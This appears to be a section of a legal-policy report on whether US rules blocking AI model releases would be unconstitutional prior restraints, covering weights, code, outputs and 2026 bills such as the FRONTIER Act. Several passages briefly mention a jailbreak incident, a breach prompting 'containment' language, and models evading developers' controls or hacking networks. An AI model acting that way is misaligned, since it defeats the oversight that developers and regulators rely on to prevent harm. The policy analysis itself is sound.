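| Case | What was held back | Power used | How long | Did it come out? | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission research, 1940 | Measurements useful for reactors and bombs | Voluntary agreement | About five years | Yes, after the war | None from the withheld papers |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Article on the hydrogen bomb | Atomic Energy Act and injunction | Nearly seven months | Yes, in another newspaper first | None known |
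| Wartime patents, 1940–45 | More than 11,000 applications | Secrecy orders | Mostly until November 1945 | Little before the orders ended | Less follow-on invention |
| Patents since 1951 | 6,471 applications in fiscal 2024 | Renewable secrecy orders | A year to several decades | Mostly unknown | Costs to inventors |
| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | Passages the NSA objected to | Voluntary review | Varied | Mostly published | None known |
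| Encryption source code, 1992–2000 | Electronic copies sent abroad | Export licences | About eight years for Bernstein | Yes, in print and from abroad | Disputed |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Experimental methods | Advisory request; Dutch export licence | Four and a half to six months | Yes, in full | None known |

### Why failures become famous

The fifth column is weak evidence that restraint doesn't work, because failed attempts are more likely to become known than successful ones. People know about Morland's article because the attempt to suppress it failed. If he had accepted the government's offer to rewrite a few passages, hardly anyone would remember the case.

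Suppose, with invented figures, that officials restrain 100 findings, of which 80 stay secret and 20 leak. Journalists hear about 15 of the 20 leaks but only five of the 80 secrets. Someone who studied the 20 known cases would find that 75% of restraints had failed, when the true figure was 20%. In general, if *f* is the share that fail, *a* the chance that the public hears of a failure and *b* the chance that it hears of a success, the failure rate in the known cases is:

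*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

The smaller *b* is, the more useless restraint appears.

The last column is biased in the other direction, because a country that saved a year of work by reading *The Progressive* would have no reason to say so. "None known" is therefore weak evidence that publication was harmless, especially for weapons programmes, which are themselves secret.

A secret can also last for decades without doing any good. British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and their employer kept the work secret until 1997. Diffie and Hellman published the concept in 1976, so for the last 21 years Britain was protecting ideas that were already available in libraries.

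Starting from a full list of restraints avoids the selection problem, so Gross's study is more informative than any of the famous cases. He used government records to identify 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 wartime secrecy orders, whether or not the inventions ever became known, and found that most of them stayed secret. But he could not measure how much harm this prevented, and secrets are unusually easy to keep in a country that is at war and cut off from foreign scientific contacts.

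Researchers may never be able to repeat the study for later decades because, under a 1982 federal records schedule, officials destroy the security-review files on a patent application ten years after its secrecy order ends.

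## Whether AI release rules would be prior restraints

A rule on releasing AI models might restrict research papers, source code, model weights, remote access to a running model, or the model's output. American courts would probably not treat these alike, so the same rule could be a prior restraint on one and an ordinary safety regulation of another. Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. Lawyers have to predict the answers from cases about films, encryption, DVDs and a video app.

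### How a court would approach the question

A court would first ask whether the rule restricts expression at all and, if so, whether it depends on the expression's content. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, under which it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest, and few rules pass. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests.

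The presumption against prior restraint is another obstacle. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban on publication, from an "administrative" one, such as a licensing system. The government can justify a classic restraint only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing system may survive if it has clear standards and the safeguards from *Freedman*. Mark and Scher therefore expect a licensing scheme for AI models to survive more easily than secrecy rules for AI research.

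If an AI model is protected speech, the procedural safeguards required by Freedman v. Maryland would not be enough to justify blocking its release. The government would also need a strong enough reason. Even with quick and fair procedures, Maryland's censors could not have banned a lawful film because they thought it dangerous.

### Research papers

Papers have the best claim to protection. A paper on a new training method is written for people to read, and courts have long protected academic work. The counterargument is that much AI research is commercial property, valued for what it makes a machine do. Mark and Scher think courts might give commercial research somewhat less protection. But even when a company funds the research, a secrecy rule stops a researcher who wants to publish from reaching willing readers.

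Mark and Scher consider a classification system modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which agencies could declare AI findings secret. Classification did not stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, so officials would still have to ask a judge for an injunction and prove the harm. In 2025 Mark and Scher thought this would be difficult because nobody had shown that AI could be destructive, whereas the government had shown that the bomb was. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that models can do damage, but the harm from a paper is still hard to call direct or immediate, because somebody would first have to train a model using its method, probably at great expense, and then misuse the model or lose control of it.

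If the government prosecutes the author after publication, a public trial can confirm or reveal more secrets. American agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline for this reason. The risk also gives officials a reason to prefer restraint in advance that is unrelated to how dangerous the paper is.

### Source code

A developer's source code includes the program that trains the model and the program that uses the finished weights to produce an answer. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect both programs, because people write and read them and teach them in graduate courses.

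In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) is less protective of these programs. He sees them mainly as instructions for getting something done, and courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing. Judges usually apply a form of intermediate scrutiny from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a draft-card burning case, and ask whether the limit on expression is incidental and no greater than necessary.

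The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the government can regulate code for what it does even if the code is speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order forbidding a hackers' magazine to post it. Other courts have upheld restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns, and have upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors.

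In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit required the seller of an automatic trading program to register with the commodities regulator. The judges reasoned that the seller meant customers to follow the program's signals without thinking about them. Commands that an AI agent sends to a computer fit that description even better, since no person reads them before the computer runs them.

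### Model weights

Mark and Scher would give model weights less First Amendment protection than Paradis would. Paradis argues that weights are data representing an enormous collection of human writing. People decide what goes into the collection and how much each part counts, much as an editor compiles an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies, the Supreme Court indicated that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

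The law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue the opposite in an article that Paradis quotes. They say that no human writes or can read the weights, so the weights are almost never anyone's expression. Mark and Scher add that engineers do not discuss a model one parameter at a time. They also compare weights to machine-readable object code, but the judges in *Bernstein* left open whether object code is protected, so no precedent supports the comparison.

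Paradis has a good answer to the point about reading, since nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, and a law against selling a particular album would still restrict speech. His position is weaker on authorship. A disc plays the songs somebody put on it, while a model produces sentences nobody chose, including some its developer tried to prevent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform hands its moderation to an AI tool.

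Choices like an editor's may well explain a model's politics, but they explain much less of its skill at breaking into networks, especially if the model improved by practising. A law against weights that express certain opinions would almost certainly face strict scrutiny, but a law that covered weights because of a measured ability to hack would be more likely to face intermediate scrutiny.

Releasing a model's weights still looks more like publication than anything else a developer does with them, because strangers can then study, alter and share them. Mark and Scher would defend a restriction by analogy with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid an American group to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, partly because any help can free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that an attack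 was imminent.

But the law in *Holder* covered only support given to terrorist organisations or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with terrorists, so although a court could extend *Holder* to open weights, it would have to extend it a long way.

### Remote access

Access to a hosted model is easier to describe as a service. The provider rents out the use of a machine, and the government already regulates how companies provide banking and telephone services. But cutting off access stops every answer, lawful or not, and Americans have a right to receive speech as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. The decision rested on the rights of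 the Americans who wanted to read the propaganda.

The most useful recent case is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2025. Congress had passed a law banning TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They assumed, without deciding, that it restricted expression, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted China's possible access to Americans' data as a sufficient reason for the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral.

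The government can therefore close off a very large channel for speech if its reason has nothing to do with what people say there. That helps justify regulating hosted models to stop agents from breaking into computers. It helps less if the government fears that a model will tell users how to make a pathogen, because then the government objects to the information itself. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow, and an American developer isn't under the control of a foreign adversary. No judge had the chance to apply that reasoning to the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

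### The model's answers

Salib's article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with free-speech rights is speaking. The model has no constitutional rights, its developer did not choose the message and may disagree with it, and the user only asked the question. Salib would still protect people's use of a model to listen or to express themselves, but less than the law protects speech itself, which would leave room for safety laws.

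Mark and Scher agree that courts are unlikely to give a model rights of its own, but they think that a user who writes with a model is speaking through it, even if the result is not quite what the user intended. This is convincing when someone asks for help with a letter to a newspaper and then sends it, but much less so when someone asks for facts they don't know and shows the answer to nobody.

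That user has a better claim as a reader. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who notes that American courts protect the words of foreign propagandists and of the dead because living people may benefit from them. But propagandists and dead authors at least meant something by their words, and Mark and Scher concede that a falling tree does not make speech just because somebody hears it.

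In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court in Florida left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Garcia sought damages for harm that had already happened, and a judge who allows such a claim might still object to an order that blocked a chatbot in advance.

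If a model's answers count as speech, testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon is probably content-based. Mark and Scher accept this but still think a carefully written rule could pass strict scrutiny, because preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. They suggest modelling the tests on companies' own risk policies, which would help show that the rule targets specific dangers.

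The government would find it harder to tailor the rule than to prove its interest. A developer that trains a model to refuse some requests can accidentally change its other answers, and Mark and Scher cite evidence that safety training sometimes increases political bias. A rule can also fail by covering too little. If anyone may lawfully print instructions in a book, a court could ask what the government gains by stopping a model from repeating them. The sceptics' second premise then becomes a constitutional argument, and the government would need evidence of marginal risk to answer it.

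### What Congress is considering

Four proposals would give the federal government some power to block a model. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

The *American AI Security Act*, which would require NSA review, comes closest to a licensing system. Gottheimer introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before releasing the model or deploying a substantially modified version. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer denied that the bill was about stopping AI.

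The *FRONTIER Act* was introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would not require permission before release, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

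Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same thresholds but gives the decision to a judge. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Reuters, citing Politico, reported on 16 October that the company's representatives had been showing the draft to lawmakers.

The Senate draft is the least developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe ones. As of September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

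| Proposal | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Deadline | Route to court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Not reported | 30 days, plus one extension of 30; the developer may deploy if the government misses the deadline | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, at an administrative hearing | A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding | The developer may go to federal court in Washington, then to the D.C. Circuit |
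| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington | Presumably Commerce, which has to ask for the order | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; none reported for the judge | Commerce has to go to court first |
| Senate draft | The government, in a form still under discussion | Undecided or unreported | Undecided or unreported | The company may challenge a decision in federal court |

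### How the proposals measure up

Gottheimer's bill deals well with a censor who fails to decide. If the NSA didn't respond, the developer would be free to go ahead, whereas Maryland's film law kept a film from being shown until the censors acted. American drug law had a rule similar to the bill's until Congress abolished it after the thalidomide disaster. But under such a rule, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind.

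The full 60 days is longer than the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court found too long for Chicago's film censors. A court might allow more time for a model, which takes longer to review than a two-hour film. The larger problem is that if the NSA does reply in time, according to MeriTalk, the developer generally has to do what the agency recommends, and the agency does not have to prove anything to a judge.

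Review before release might be acceptable if a court regards it as content-neutral, as the Supreme Court regarded Chicago's park permits. Gottheimer's bill covers cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The cyber part is arguably neutral, but the weapons part seems closer to judging what a model may tell people, so it would probably need stronger safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act has more of those safeguards. Each order must include its reasons and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". For weapons, this limits the definition to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already public, and should make the rule easier to defend as narrowly tailored.

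But the Secretary can stop a model without going to court, and the developer has to bring any challenge. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. If *Freedman* applies in full, that is far too long. The argument for allowing such orders is that Commerce would be stopping one model on evidence of danger, while all the others stayed on sale.

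The bill would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to respond to the export order of June 2026, but it may not fully address it, because Commerce could say it was acting for a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the model.

Anthropic's draft follows the courts' preferences most closely, because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The draft would also bar every other department from suspending one. Anthropic has obvious reasons to want these limits, since it lost two products in June without a hearing, and nothing in the public evidence about the Amazon jailbreak suggests an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson for the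 company, whose models the law would cover, calling its proposals "sensible policies".

High thresholds can block a delay even when it is warranted. If testers think a model has a one-in-ten chance of helping someone start an epidemic within two years, the expected harm could easily justify a delay, but few judges would call the risk imminent. Much of the case for review depends on acting before anybody can be sure, and the law on classic prior restraints is designed to prevent that.

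Congress might not have to set such a strict standard. If a court treated a release rule as a regulation of what models can do, or relied on *Holder*, the government would not need to prove that disaster was imminent. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would send cases to the federal courts in Washington, where the precedents are fairly helpful to the government. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to block a law against bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, reasoning that the law might make some expression in code harder but did not target that expression.

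A complete ban would be more vulnerable to a prior-restraint challenge. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI. If it doesn't, the ban would raise no free-speech problem.

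### Where the bills stand

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add language prompted by the Hugging Face breach. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Gottheimer's bill is with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

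Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, while Trump remains president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on the core ideas and had not agreed on whether federal law should override state rules.

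### Why mandatory disclosure raises its own objection

People who oppose letting the government block AI releases often suggest a disclosure requirement as a milder rule. Such a requirement lets a developer release a model without an official's approval, so it is not a prior restraint. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, and a law that makes a company publish a statement about its product compels speech.

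Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the starting point when the government dictates what someone has to say.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. Under a test from the *Central Hudson* case, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not demand more than necessary.
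- The most lenient test comes from a case called *Zauderer*. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden.

Most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test, but judges have become less willing to use it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. It later rejected mandatory cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

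The first important AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than a more lenient one. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case. The company's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still pending in June.

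Laws about safety plans, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, may be harder to defend than AB 2013, which mostly requires companies to disclose facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online companies to report on the dangers their services posed to children. The court objected that companies had to "opine on" the risk of harmful content. Those reports would have gone only to the state's attorney general, on request, so keeping AI reports confidential might not overcome the same objection.

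One good reply is that SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, and the Ninth Circuit suggested in another case that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. Another is that a warning about a model that might attack computer networks is closer to an ordinary product safety warning than a report about hateful posts is, so a court could reasonably accept it as commercial speech.

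The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53. It would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety at least every six months, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A company could have to post on its own website an outside assessor's opinion that its safeguards are inadequate. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges seem warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message.

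They advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. By that standard, a law requiring test scores and accident dates would be fairly safe. A law requiring a developer to state how likely its model is to cause a disaster would be easier to challenge, although the public probably wants that information most.
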